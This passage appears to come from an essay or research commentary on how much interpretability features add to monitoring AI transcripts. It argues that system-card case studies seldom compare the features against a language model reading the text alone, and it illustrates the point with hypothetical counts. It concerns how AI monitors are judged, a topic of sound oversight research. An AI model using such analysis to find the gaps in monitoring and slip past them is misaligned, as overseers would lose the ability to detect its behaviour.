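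But the models in this test already knew which behavior to explain, and the researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Monitoring requires finding the behavior among thousands of transcripts, which Karvonen and colleagues accept as a real use of the tools. The tools' value for monitoring depends on what a reader would find from the transcripts alone, and most system-card case studies don't include that comparison. If the features flagged six of ten cases and a language model reading only the text would have found two of those six, the features added four, whereas they would have added none if the model had found all six.
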